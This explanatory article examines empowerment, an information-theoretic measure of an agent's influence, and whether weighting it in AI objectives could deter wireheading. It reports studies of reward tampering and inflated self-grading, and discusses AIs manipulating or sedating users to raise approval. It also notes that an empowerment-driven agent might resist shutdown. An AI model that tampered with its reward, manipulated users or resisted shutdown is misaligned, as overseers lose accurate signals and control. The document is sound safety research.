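# Empowerment as a Term in AI Objectives: Can Valuing Influence Keep an Agent from Wireheading?

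## Wireheading, loss of agency and the definition of empowerment

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. It is high when the agent could reliably bring about many different outcomes, and zero when its actions make no difference. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots. It has since entered discussion of wireheading, an AI safety problem in which a system gets a high score by taking over the signal that measures success and neglects what its designers built the signal to measure.

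The proposal is to make the AI value influence over events as well as its reward. The influence could be its own or that of the people it affects. An agent that withdrew from the world to generate its own reward might then lose more value from reduced influence than it gained from the extra reward. Most research on empowerment had other purposes, such as exploration, robustness or helping a user whose goals the system does not know. Its application to wireheading is often a later inference that does not appear in the original papers.

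### Reward and how an agent can seize it

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives an observation and a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A utility function is more general and assigns a value to every outcome, or to every history of actions and observations. Designers use the reward or utility function as a stand-in for something they care about in the world. Problems arise when the agent can manipulate this stand-in directly.

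Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a clear example of wireheading. They trained two small language models on three tasks, including summarising a news article in one sentence. In one version of the training, the model graded its own summary, and the grade was its reward. Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure supplied the reward, reward and quality were both around 0.20. In a third version, the model graded itself, but the grade had no effect on its reward. It still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward. Some of the inflation is therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the rest comes from the link between grade and reward.

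Their argument for this assumes that a tampering action is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some amount $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later is worth $\gamma$ times as much. Tampering forever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, while one step of honest work followed by the best possible future is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Tampering is therefore worth more by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, whatever the discount factor. This result would need to be recalculated if tampering carried a penalty or were only sometimes available.

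The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that the rats lost interest in food, water and sleep and would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. He considers counterfeiting money and cheating in exams to be related human behaviors. Africa and Ting define wireheading more narrowly, as reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. In other reward hacking, the agent leaves the measurement alone and exploits how poorly it captures the designers' intention.

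Theorists often study wireheading with an imagined device that *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) calls a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent, and the agent can program it to rewrite observations before they arrive. An agent whose reward is part of its observations can use the box to set that reward to the maximum and leave it there.

### Agents whose actions no longer matter

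A second kind of failure, collapse, is often confused with the first. In the sense that matters for empowerment, an agent collapses when it settles into a low-agency state, where its actions make little or no difference to what happens next. Yampolskiy's oldest machine example of this is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries, and which could rewrite its own rules of judgment. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it the next morning in what he described as a "dead" mode. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and had then met the new standard by shutting itself off.

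In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) describe the limiting case, a terminal state in which every action leads back to the same state. They treat it as one end of a scale. Actions vary in how hard they are to undo and in how wide a range of futures they leave open. Neither unscrewing the lid of a jar nor smashing the jar leads to a terminal state, but only the first is easy to reverse. The number or variety of futures an agent can still reach is called its optionality.

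Wireheading does not necessarily make an agent collapse. Ring and Orseau note that people compare their reward-seeking agent to a drug user, but it keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives a working example. Metoyer trained agents in a small grid world where the task was to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial needs that built up over time, and they earned a reward for relieving a need. Some agents had an extra action that reset all the needs to zero. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and they learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the extra action.

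The objective did not favour giving up on the task. The needs could add at most 0.75 to an agent's reward over an episode, and on every layout checked, Metoyer found a route that solved the task and earned more than giving up. On the best routes, the agent pressed the button once or twice and then went to the goal. The learning algorithm failed to find these routes, but a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to get agents solving the task again in every run. The agents' other actions worked throughout, so an agent staying at its button could have walked to the key at any moment.

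### Why its inventors wanted a drive without a task

The first papers on empowerment were motivated by problems in engineering and biology, not by safety. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv start from the problem that people who build adaptive systems have to write and tune a new utility function for each task, whereas nature presumably has a more general method. *Empowerment*, their companion paper of the same year, adds a biological puzzle. A single wrong action can kill an animal, and populations are small, so death provides feedback too sparse to have taught each species what to do in each situation.

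They hypothesize that organisms might benefit from a utility function that is local and universal. A local function is one the organism can work out from its nearby possibilities, without a long history or a map of the whole world, and a universal one uses the same formula for every body and niche. They looked at quantities that seem to serve as such a function in particular cases, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group or the money in a person's bank account, each of which brings more options as it increases. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves a player has available.

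Counting moves is too crude, however, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several. Information theory handles both complications, and the resulting advice to the agent is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." A rule that applies only when everything else is equal is a tie-breaker, or a default for an animal with no more pressing goal. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) similarly offers it as a guide to behaviour wherever more specific drives have not yet formed. Serving as a standing counterweight to a reward that the agent badly wants to collect is a considerably more demanding role.

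### The formula

The definition rests on two older ideas. Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. If $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about a variable $Y$ in bits (one bit for a fair coin) and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you know $X$, then

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Now let $X$ be a message that somebody sends and $Y$ the message that arrives. How much $Y$ reveals about $X$ depends on the line, but also on the sender: someone who always sends the same message conveys nothing over a perfect line. Channel capacity removes that dependence. It is the most mutual information the channel can carry when the sender chooses the inputs as well as possible:

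$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as the sender and its own later observations as the receiver. The agent performs a sequence of $n$ actions $A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1}$, the world responds, and the agent's sensors then read $S_{t+n}$. Its $n$-step empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n}).$$

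The horizon $n$ is the number of future steps the measure covers. In this version, the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (November 2026) uses a variant in which each action can depend on what has happened so far. The variant's value is never lower than that of the fixed-sequence version.

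Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on what an agent could do. Belikov (2026) writes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, but not on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). An agent "maximises empowerment" by moving to states where the capacity is high, so idleness alone does not lower its empowerment. A robot that stands still all day in the middle of a large room scores as well as one that runs around in it, and Eurisko's night of inactivity would have lowered its empowerment only once it switched itself off.

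The formula also leaves open where to measure the results. The 2005 papers by Klyubin and colleagues measure them at the agent's own sensors, so that only differences the agent can perceive count. This settles cases that would otherwise depend on where one looks. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same outcome if one looks only at the page, but different outcomes if one includes what the reader feels. Similarly, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, you will never know you have that control.

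Other writers, including Belikov, measure influence at later states of the world. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) states that, in deterministic worlds, sensor-based and state-based empowerment agree if the end states the agent would use to achieve its maximum influence all look different to it. A delusion box breaks this correspondence between observations and states, so the choice of version matters for wireheading.

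### A worked example on a grid

An agent on a grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. Its sensor reports its position. Every move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, in which case the agent stays put. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (2013) shows that the formula becomes simple in a deterministic world like this. The actions fully determine the outcome, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the agent only has to maximize $H(S)$, which it does by making every reachable cell equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

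| Position | Cells, one step | Bits | Cells, two steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Locked cell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In two steps on open floor, the agent can make 25 different sequences of moves but reach only 13 cells, because some sequences end in the same place, as left-then-right and stay-then-stay do. Multiple sequences with the same result add no more empowerment than one. In $n$ steps the agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells. In the locked cell it still has five actions, but they all have the same effect. Klyubin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a predator. Once it has eaten the agent, every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero.

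Objects the agent can move raise its empowerment if it can perceive them. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the floor and computed empowerment over five steps. Without the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits. When the agent could push the box and sense where it was, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box, because the agent could reach the same cell with the box in different places. When it could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent changed the world just as much.

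The measure also depends on the horizon. In the middle of a sealed room three cells wide and three deep, an agent with a one-step horizon can reach 5 cells, the same as on open floor, so the walls don't affect its score. At two steps, it can reach 9 cells (3.17 bits) in the room and 13 on open floor. At ten steps, it can still reach only 9 in the room, but 221 (7.79 bits) on open floor. With a short horizon, a trap can therefore score as high as open space. A very long horizon can also hide differences between places. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent with a 100-step horizon in a 10 by 10 maze can reach every cell from every other, so all cells score the same and the measure gives no reason to prefer any of them.

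### Noise

Reachable cells are only half of the matter, because an outcome that the agent cannot reliably bring about should count for less. Consider a switch with two positions and a lamp that the switch is supposed to turn on and off. If it always works, the agent controls one bit. Suppose that it misfires 10% of the time, leaving the lamp in the opposite state to the one the agent chose. The agent does best by using the two positions equally often, which makes $H(S) = 1$ bit. Knowing which position it chose leaves some uncertainty about the lamp:

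$$H(S \mid A) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

That leaves an empowerment of about 0.53 bits, so a failure rate of one in ten removes nearly half of the agent's control. At a 50% failure rate, the remaining uncertainty is a full bit and empowerment is zero, even though the lamp still goes on and off and both states remain reachable. If the switch misfires every time, empowerment is a full bit again, because the switch reliably produces the opposite result and the formula doesn't account for which result anyone wanted.

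Activity in the world is thus no evidence of control. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gives the extreme case, a system whose state keeps changing but where the agent has only one available action, so the agent's empowerment is zero at every horizon. An agent watching a screen of random images is in much the same position if its actions do not affect the images. Empowerment therefore differs from simpler measures of variety, which would give the screen a high score.

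One can compute all of this exactly for a switch or a small grid, but larger environments need approximations, whose reliability is a separate point of dispute.

### Adding empowerment to a reward

A mixed objective is a task reward plus a weight times an empowerment term. In the simplest form, an agent in state $s$ collects

$$r(s) + \beta\,\mathfrak{E}_n(s)$$

at each step, where $r$ is the task reward and the weight $\beta$ sets how much reward one bit of influence is worth. Metoyer's agents had an objective of the same additive shape, with relief of needs where empowerment stands here and a weight of 1. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes the mildest effect of such a term: if a region with many possible actions and a region with few pay the same reward, an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the first, where a pure reward-seeker would be indifferent.

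To prevent wireheading, the empowerment term has to do more than break ties. Suppose that honest work on the open floor yields a reward of 0.6 per step, and that tampering yields 1 but requires the agent to shut itself in the locked cell. With a horizon of one step, honest work is worth $0.6 + 2.32\beta$ and tampering is worth 1, so honest work is the better choice at any weight $\beta$ above about 0.17. If the tampering switch is on the open floor instead, both options gain the same $2.32\beta$, and tampering is the better choice at every weight.

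The empowerment term can therefore help only where tampering reduces the agent's influence as the term measures it. Metoyer's button would not have reduced its users' influence. Those agents could observe their own needs, so the button would, if anything, have slightly raised their empowerment under a sensor-based measure, because it gave them one more way to change what they perceived.

Designers also cannot simply increase the weight on empowerment. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that only maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state that offers little of it. On the grid, an agent at a goal in a corner has 0.74 bits less empowerment than on the open floor, and the reward for being there has to make up for that loss.

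These examples all concern self-empowerment, the AI's own capacity to influence events. The same mathematics applies to human empowerment, the capacity of the people the AI affects. The person's actions become the input to the channel, and the AI's behaviour becomes part of the channel, helping or hindering what the person tries to do. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the idea of giving an AI the task of empowering people goes back at least to work by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani in 2017. The idea is attractive because an AI can widen a person's options without first working out what the person wants.

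*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates the measure with two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment because it can leave, even if it never does. If that agent is an AI and the other is a person, the two versions of the mixed objective favour different actions. Self-empowerment gives the AI a reason to keep the key but none to unlock the other door, whereas human empowerment favours unlocking it.

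## The view that an AI should value its own capacity to act

With a self-empowerment term, a designer can discourage an agent from disabling itself without listing the ways it might happen and attaching a penalty to each. Such a list would have gaps, since nobody can foresee every ditch a robot might drive into or every setting a program might change. A robot with a flat battery and a robot shut in a cupboard have little in common physically, but both score near zero on empowerment because neither can do much to affect what happens next.

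Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, make the fullest recent case for building agents this way. They argue that an agent seeking empowerment should avoid terminal states, where it would have no empowerment, and any path likely to narrow its options. They measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it, which are infinite for a terminal state. In their view, an agent that has learned from experience which changes it can't undo would be cautious about drastic decisions and would turn down gambles that offer a high reward but can't be reversed.

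Wireheading would be such a gamble if it left the agent trapped, but this is an inference. Christov-Moore and colleagues focus mainly on robots that must sustain themselves in settings such as eldercare and disaster response, and they propose a research framework without testing an agent of their own. They also concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, though they think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

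The argument applies less well to passivity than to death or entrapment. The empowerment term penalises an agent for losing the means to act, but in its standard form it does not penalise an agent for failing to use them.

There is some evidence that a general drive of this kind can produce sensible survival behaviour. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite work on the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents try to follow as varied a path through actions and states as they can. Death ends all variety, so the agents avoid it without any reward for staying alive. They walk straight to food when their energy is low and otherwise roam.

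Empowerment and occupancy maximisation differ in how they treat noise. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. The occupancy objective adds the unpredictability of the agent's actions to that of the next state given its action. Empowerment subtracts the second quantity, which is noise. Because the occupancy objective rewards this noise, a screen of random images could satisfy an agent that maximises occupancy.

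### Choosing goals without a reward

The most radical design removes the reward altogether. *Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes a "Self-Preserving Agent" with a simulated physiology. If the agent fails to find and carry out plans that sustain it, it enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. It chooses its goals with a valence function, which measures how much following a given plan would change its empowerment. Ringstrom offers the agent as a proof of principle that a self-preserving system can work without maximising reward.

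Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, develop the method further. Their example is a honey badger in a grid world that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend. It also has to drink often enough to stay alive and find a key to a door in a mountain pass. The badger plans in two stages. It first works out, for each smaller goal, the best achievable probability $\kappa$ of reaching that goal without breaking a constraint:

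$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \Big[ f_g f_c + (1-f_g)\, f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\kappa(x') \Big].$$

Here $f_g$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ completes the goal, and $f_c$ is the probability that it breaks no constraint. The first term covers success now, and the second covers getting through this step safely and succeeding later. If the goal is two steps away and each step has a 10% risk of a violation, $\kappa$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

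The badger then has a set of ready-made policies, such as "go to the lake and drink", and a prediction $G$ of where and when each of them will end. It looks for the sequence of policies $\mu$ with the highest expected valence:

$$\mu^* = \arg\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}_n(G \mid s_\mu) - \mathfrak{E}_n(G \mid s)\big],$$

where $s$ is its present state and $s_\mu$ the state in which the plan leaves it. All plans start from the same state, so the subtraction doesn't affect which of them wins. The agent simply picks the plan that it expects to leave it with the most empowerment. The subtraction matters more when the agent values an object. The key is worth the badger's empowerment with the key minus its empowerment without it, with everything else held fixed.

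Ringstrom and Schrater compute the value of a key in two ways. When the inputs to the channel are single moves and the horizon is three steps, having the key raises empowerment only near the door, because the agent can't reach the door in time from anywhere else. When the inputs are whole policies, the key is valuable everywhere on the map. Without the key, the agent can complete only one task, so its empowerment over policies is zero, even though it can still walk around freely. An agent's measured empowerment therefore depends heavily on what its designers count as an option.

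This design removes one target for wireheading, because there is no incoming reward for the agent to seize. Ringstrom and Schrater stress that the agent derives all its values from its world model. An error in that model, or manipulation of it, could still mislead the agent. A rule that chose goals purely by valence would also have the badger deliver the honey only if doing so left it with more control than the alternatives. Anyone who wants the honey delivered even when it doesn't has to add that as a separate requirement.

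The method also has practical limits. The number of possible plans can grow exponentially with their length. The method also tends to be overcautious, because it maximises the probability of success, and any chance of breaking a constraint lowers that probability.

### Reward and empowerment in one equation

Most designers have a task in mind and want to keep the reward. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, show how to put both into a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning ahead in reinforcement learning. It defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. Their agent maximises the expected value of

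$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left( \alpha\, R(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \frac{p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} \right).$$

The weight on reward is $\alpha$, and the weight on empowerment is $\beta$. $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(a \mid s', s)$ is the probability that it took $a$, given that it started in $s$ and the outcome was $s'$. The logarithm is large when the outcome reveals which action the agent took. Suppose an agent on the open floor chooses evenly among its five actions, so $\pi = 1/5$. Each action leads to a different cell, so the outcome reveals the action and $p = 1$. The bonus is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In the locked cell, the outcome reveals nothing about the action, so $p$ stays at $1/5$ and the bonus is zero.

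In this version the bonus depends on what the agent actually does. If the agent always stands still, $\pi$ and $p$ are both 1 and the bonus is zero, so the term penalises inaction. However, the agent has to act somewhat randomly to get the bonus. Leibfried and colleagues also describe a second version that computes empowerment separately and adds it to the reward as a fixed bonus for each state. In that version, as with standard empowerment, an idle agent in a good position keeps its score.

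They proved that, if the reward is bounded, the first objective has a unique best value for every state and repeated updates converge to it. They also tested both versions on simulated robots, with ten runs per task. The empowerment term improved early learning on tasks such as balancing a pendulum and on some harder ones, including walking on four legs. It did not consistently beat soft actor-critic, the strongest of the standard algorithms they compared it with. They explained that a reward function may favour states with low empowerment, in which case the two signals conflict.

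This conflict is a nuisance for a designer who wants faster learning, but a defence against wireheading would depend on it, because the empowerment term has to oppose the reward where the reward has become misleading. Ideally the term would oppose the reward only there, but a single weight applies equally whether or not the reward is misleading.

### Options as insurance against a change of goal

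Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, combine the two quantities differently. Their measure counts only the options that are compatible with doing a task well enough:

$$\max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h; S_{t+h}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,A^h)\big] \ge \bar{Q}.$$

$Q(s,a^h)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a sequence of $h$ actions and then acts optimally, and $\bar{Q}$ is the minimum the designers will accept. To solve the problem, they add $\mu$ times $Q$ to the mutual information. (This $\mu$ is a number, unrelated to the badger's plans.) At $\mu = 0$ the agent seeks only empowerment, and at very high values it pursues only the task.

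The test worlds are grids in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and in most of them the agent slips sideways on one move in five. On a 9 by 9 grid with $\mu = 0$, the agent averages 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment and 1.78 units less reward than with the best behaviour. As $\mu$ rises, both figures fall towards zero. An agent that has to take the fastest route has little freedom in choosing its moves, especially near the goal.

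At intermediate settings of $\mu$, the agent can fail to reach its goal. In one grid, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, where the agent would have few options. At $\mu = 0.03$ it stopped at the entrance, at 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. The empowerment term is meant to prevent passivity, but it can cause a form of passivity by giving an agent that has found a good position a reason to stay there.

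Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that, in return for the lost reward, the agent is better able to cope with new goals. To test this, they ran 10,000 simulated trials comparing an agent that took the shortest route through a tunnel with one that took a longer route through open space. After the agent had taken between five and eight steps, they moved the goal to a random place. After the change, the second agent did no worse and perhaps slightly better. This benefit is small, given that the goal moved in every trial, which is the case most favourable to the longer route. If the goal had stayed where it was, the agent on the longer route would only have arrived later.

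Empowerment can also lead an agent to delay choosing between goals. In another grid, the route to one goal crossed cells with an extra penalty, and the route to the other crossed cells where the agent slipped 20% of the time. At both task weights tested, the agent followed a central corridor that kept both goals within easy reach and left it only when it had to choose. With the lower weight on the task, it accepted the penalty to keep control of its movements. With the higher weight, it crossed the slippery cells, as a pure reward-seeker would.

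These experiments assume that the agent knows how its world works and sees the whole state correctly, and they give it no reward channel to tamper with. Neither Catenacci Volpi and Polani nor Leibfried and colleagues claim that their methods prevent wireheading.

In a more ambitious version of the argument from uncertainty, an advanced agent would value empowerment without anyone adding a term for it. Such an agent can't predict what abilities it will gain, what its surroundings will be like or whether it will revise its goals. If it doesn't know which resources will matter to it, it has reason to keep many futures within reach and to be wary of irreversible steps, whatever it ultimately wants. If it learned to rewrite itself, it would have no motive to delete this habit, because the habit serves its interests. Proponents extend the reasoning to people, who come up with ideas that the AI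 could not have produced alone. The AI would have reason to leave them free, but only as long as they open up more futures than they close.

Proponents concede that nobody knows how to measure the range of accessible futures, and that this could be fatal to the proposal. Possible proxies include the diversity of cultures and technologies and the speed at which systems recover from shocks. But an agent could raise any such measure without keeping real options open, which is close to wireheading, the problem the proposal was supposed to solve.

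The argument also relies on the agent being unsure of its goals. If an agent's only goal is a high number in a register, and it has learned how to set that number, it has much less to be unsure about. It has reason to keep the options that protect the register, but it can give up the others.

### The price of a bit

How strong does an empowerment term have to be? Suppose that honest work pays 0.6 per step and leaves the agent with 3 bits of empowerment, while wireheading pays 1 and leaves it with none. With a weight of $\beta$ per bit, the agent works if

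$$0.6 + 3\beta > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad \beta > \frac{0.4}{3} \approx 0.133.$$

Each option yields the same amount at every step, so the discount factor cancels out and a patient agent makes the same choice as an impatient one.

The result depends heavily on how large a reward the seized signal can give. If it can give 10, the weight has to exceed $9.4/3 \approx 3.13$. The reward is far larger in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration set in a grid world. A special tile there lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that the programming language JavaScript can safely handle.

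| Reward from the seized signal | Weight needed | Bits worth as much as the whole task reward of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| $10^{16}$ | about $3 \times 10^{15}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The last column shows the drawback of a high weight. In the first row, the agent would give up the task only for a gain of 4.5 bits. In the second, it would do so for a gain of 0.2 bits, and in the third for almost any gain.

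The grid from the previous section's worked example shows how this can leave no weight that works. Suppose the agent can do its job only in a corner, where it earns a reward of 0.6 and has 1.58 bits of empowerment. It can also idle on the open floor for no reward and 2.32 bits, or tamper in the locked cell, where it has no bits. It prefers working to idling only if the weight on empowerment is below about 0.81. If tampering earns 1, it prefers working to tampering only if the weight is above about 0.25, so any weight between those two values works. If tampering earns more than about 1.9, no weight works. When tampering earns 10, for example, the agent tampers at any weight below about 4.3 and idles at any weight above that.

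A finite weight on empowerment discourages an agent from giving up influence but doesn't rule it out. The term's value is limited because an agent's empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences available to it. With five actions, the limit is 2.32 bits for each step of the horizon. If the reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward will always outweigh the term.

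Leibfried and colleagues needed a bounded reward to prove convergence, and a designer who relies on a fixed weight needs one to choose that weight. The limit has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. A line of code that cuts off rewards above 1 doesn't help if the agent can edit the code, but a physical register that cannot hold a number above 255 is harder to get around. Another approach is to give the agent needs that can be fully met, as in a video game where a character can carry at most 999 coins. Tampering with the coin count then gains the agent no more than 999 coins, whereas an agent whose reward accumulates without limit can always gain more by tampering.

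If designers can protect the limit on reward, they may be able to protect the signal itself. Africa and Ting favour protecting the signal, and conclude that preventing wireheading requires architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. An empowerment term is most useful in the intermediate case, where the signal is vulnerable but the maximum reward is known and modest.

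### A minimum instead of a price

The obvious alternative is to set a minimum for empowerment. The agent then maximises its reward only among actions that leave it with at least, say, 2 bits. This allows honest work, which leaves it with 3 bits, and rules out wireheading, which leaves it with none, however large the reward. The designer therefore no longer needs to know the largest possible reward.

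If the floor applies to expected empowerment, the agent can tamper with a probability of one in three and still average 2 bits. To prevent this, the floor has to apply to every outcome. But in a noisy world nearly every action carries a small risk of a disabling accident, so a strict floor could forbid almost everything the agent might do. Designers would have to decide how much risk to accept. They would also have to allow for legitimate work in tight places, because a robot that may never drop below 2 bits can't pass through a narrow tunnel, even when a person is waiting at the other end.

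Catenacci Volpi and Polani set their minimum on task reward instead and let the agent maximise empowerment subject to it. If the minimum is 0.5, honest work satisfies it, and the agent does not need the extra reward from tampering. But the designers need to know how much reward honest work can earn, because the agent could meet a minimum of 0.8 only by tampering some of the time. Even a low minimum can fail when tampering yields a very large reward, because the requirement applies to an average. The agent could idle wherever it has the most options and tamper just often enough to raise the average to the minimum.

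Catenacci Volpi and Polani found it hard to choose a suitable minimum for each state, so they used the same $\mu$ everywhere in their experiments. Fixing $\mu$ turns the minimum back into a fixed weight on empowerment, so a large enough $Q$ can outweigh any loss of empowerment.

A similar shift from a hard limit to a penalty that enough reward can outweigh occurs in robotics. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes using empowerment and related measures as runtime safety filters. A runtime filter usually sits between the agent and its motors and blocks unsafe actions however much reward they would earn, so it would be a hard limit. The experiments the paper describes, however, subtract a weighted penalty from the reward when the robot moves towards states with low empowerment.

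The plan has two phases. The first uses a simulated pendulum to compare several ways of estimating the robot's control, along with explicit penalties near the boundaries. In the second, a robot arm picks up and places objects in a workspace with forbidden zones, while the experimenter varies the weights and records collisions, retreats from low-control states and completed tasks. Rifel expects higher weights to make the robot safer but slower to learn. The published abstract gives expected results but no data.

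Rifel also suggests starting with high penalties and relaxing them once the robot has basic safe habits. This makes sense for collisions, which are most common early in training. It would be risky as a defence against wireheading, because the agent would become more likely to discover how to tamper with its reward as its skill grew and the penalty fell.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent that values both reward and empowerment will wirehead when it can. Leibfried and colleagues, and Catenacci Volpi and Polani, tested such mixed objectives, but in worlds where the agent could not tamper with its reward. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, classified the ways an agent can wirehead when parts of it belong to the world it acts on. They tested some of these, but did not study empowerment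 as a remedy. Africa and Ting and Metoyer observed trained systems exploiting a signal they could control, also without an empowerment term.

A first test would not be hard to build. The grid world of *AIXIjs* is small enough for exact calculation, and an experimenter could vary the reward from the tile, the weight on empowerment and how much control the agent loses by stepping on the tile. The loss of control matters most, because in the original demonstration the tile overwrites only the reward. The agent can presumably still move and see as before, so no weight on empowerment would deter it.

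The test would also have to use agents that learn, because the calculations above show only which behaviour is best under the objective. Metoyer's agents with the reset button rarely learned the behaviour that earned the most reward.

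## The view that an AI should value people's capacity to act

A self-empowerment term does not discourage an AI from wireheading by manipulating the people who determine its reward, because the AI's own influence would stay the same or grow. Suppose the reward is how happy users say they are, or how much they approve of the AI's work. Even if the AI cannot alter the stored reward directly, it could raise it by sedating users, giving them something addictive, or persuading them to want whatever is easiest to provide.

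Some researchers therefore use the term to measure people's empowerment. A sedated person can bring about very little, so if human empowerment has enough weight in the objective, sedating users would lower the AI's score more than their reported happiness would raise it.

Manipulation is harder to detect. Suppose a person has four options with four different results and picks each equally often, which gives them 2 bits of influence. An AI then persuades them to pick one option 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Their empowerment is still 2 bits, because the formula uses the best possible pattern of choices rather than the person's own. A measure based on what the person does would drop to about 0.24 bits, but it would drop just as far if the person had tried all four options and settled on a favourite. Proposals for empowering people differ in which of these quantities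 they use, and neither quantity distinguishes manipulation from a change of mind.

Only a few of the writers who propose empowering people, mainly those concerned with manipulation and addiction, apply the idea to those problems themselves.

### Replacing Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, try to get similar behaviour without relying on language. Lawyers still argue about what "harm" means, and a robot with a very different body and senses is unlikely to do better. Salge and Polani replace each law with a channel capacity:

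| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | Protect people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Obey people |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Protect yourself |

Simulations of a person and a robot in a room illustrate the idea. In one, a laser beam stops the person but not the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, because the person can then walk past. Nobody had to tell the robot what a laser was. The benefit appears only when the person is close enough to cross the beam within the horizon. If the robot stands right beside the person, it gets in the way and human empowerment falls.

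In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever it comes too close to the person. Its own empowerment is zero there, so a robot that valued only its own empowerment would keep its distance. Transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person can stop the robot or leave it running by stepping forward or back. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani conclude that control over something both parties can affect is a limited resource, so a robot should maximise the person's influence over it rather than its own influence over the person.

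Transfer empowerment rewards responsiveness, which is a weaker requirement than obedience. In a third simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, and transfer empowerment is high wherever it has a clear view. A robot that always moved the opposite way would score equally well, because the formula only requires a consistent response. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn the pattern and use it to command the robot.

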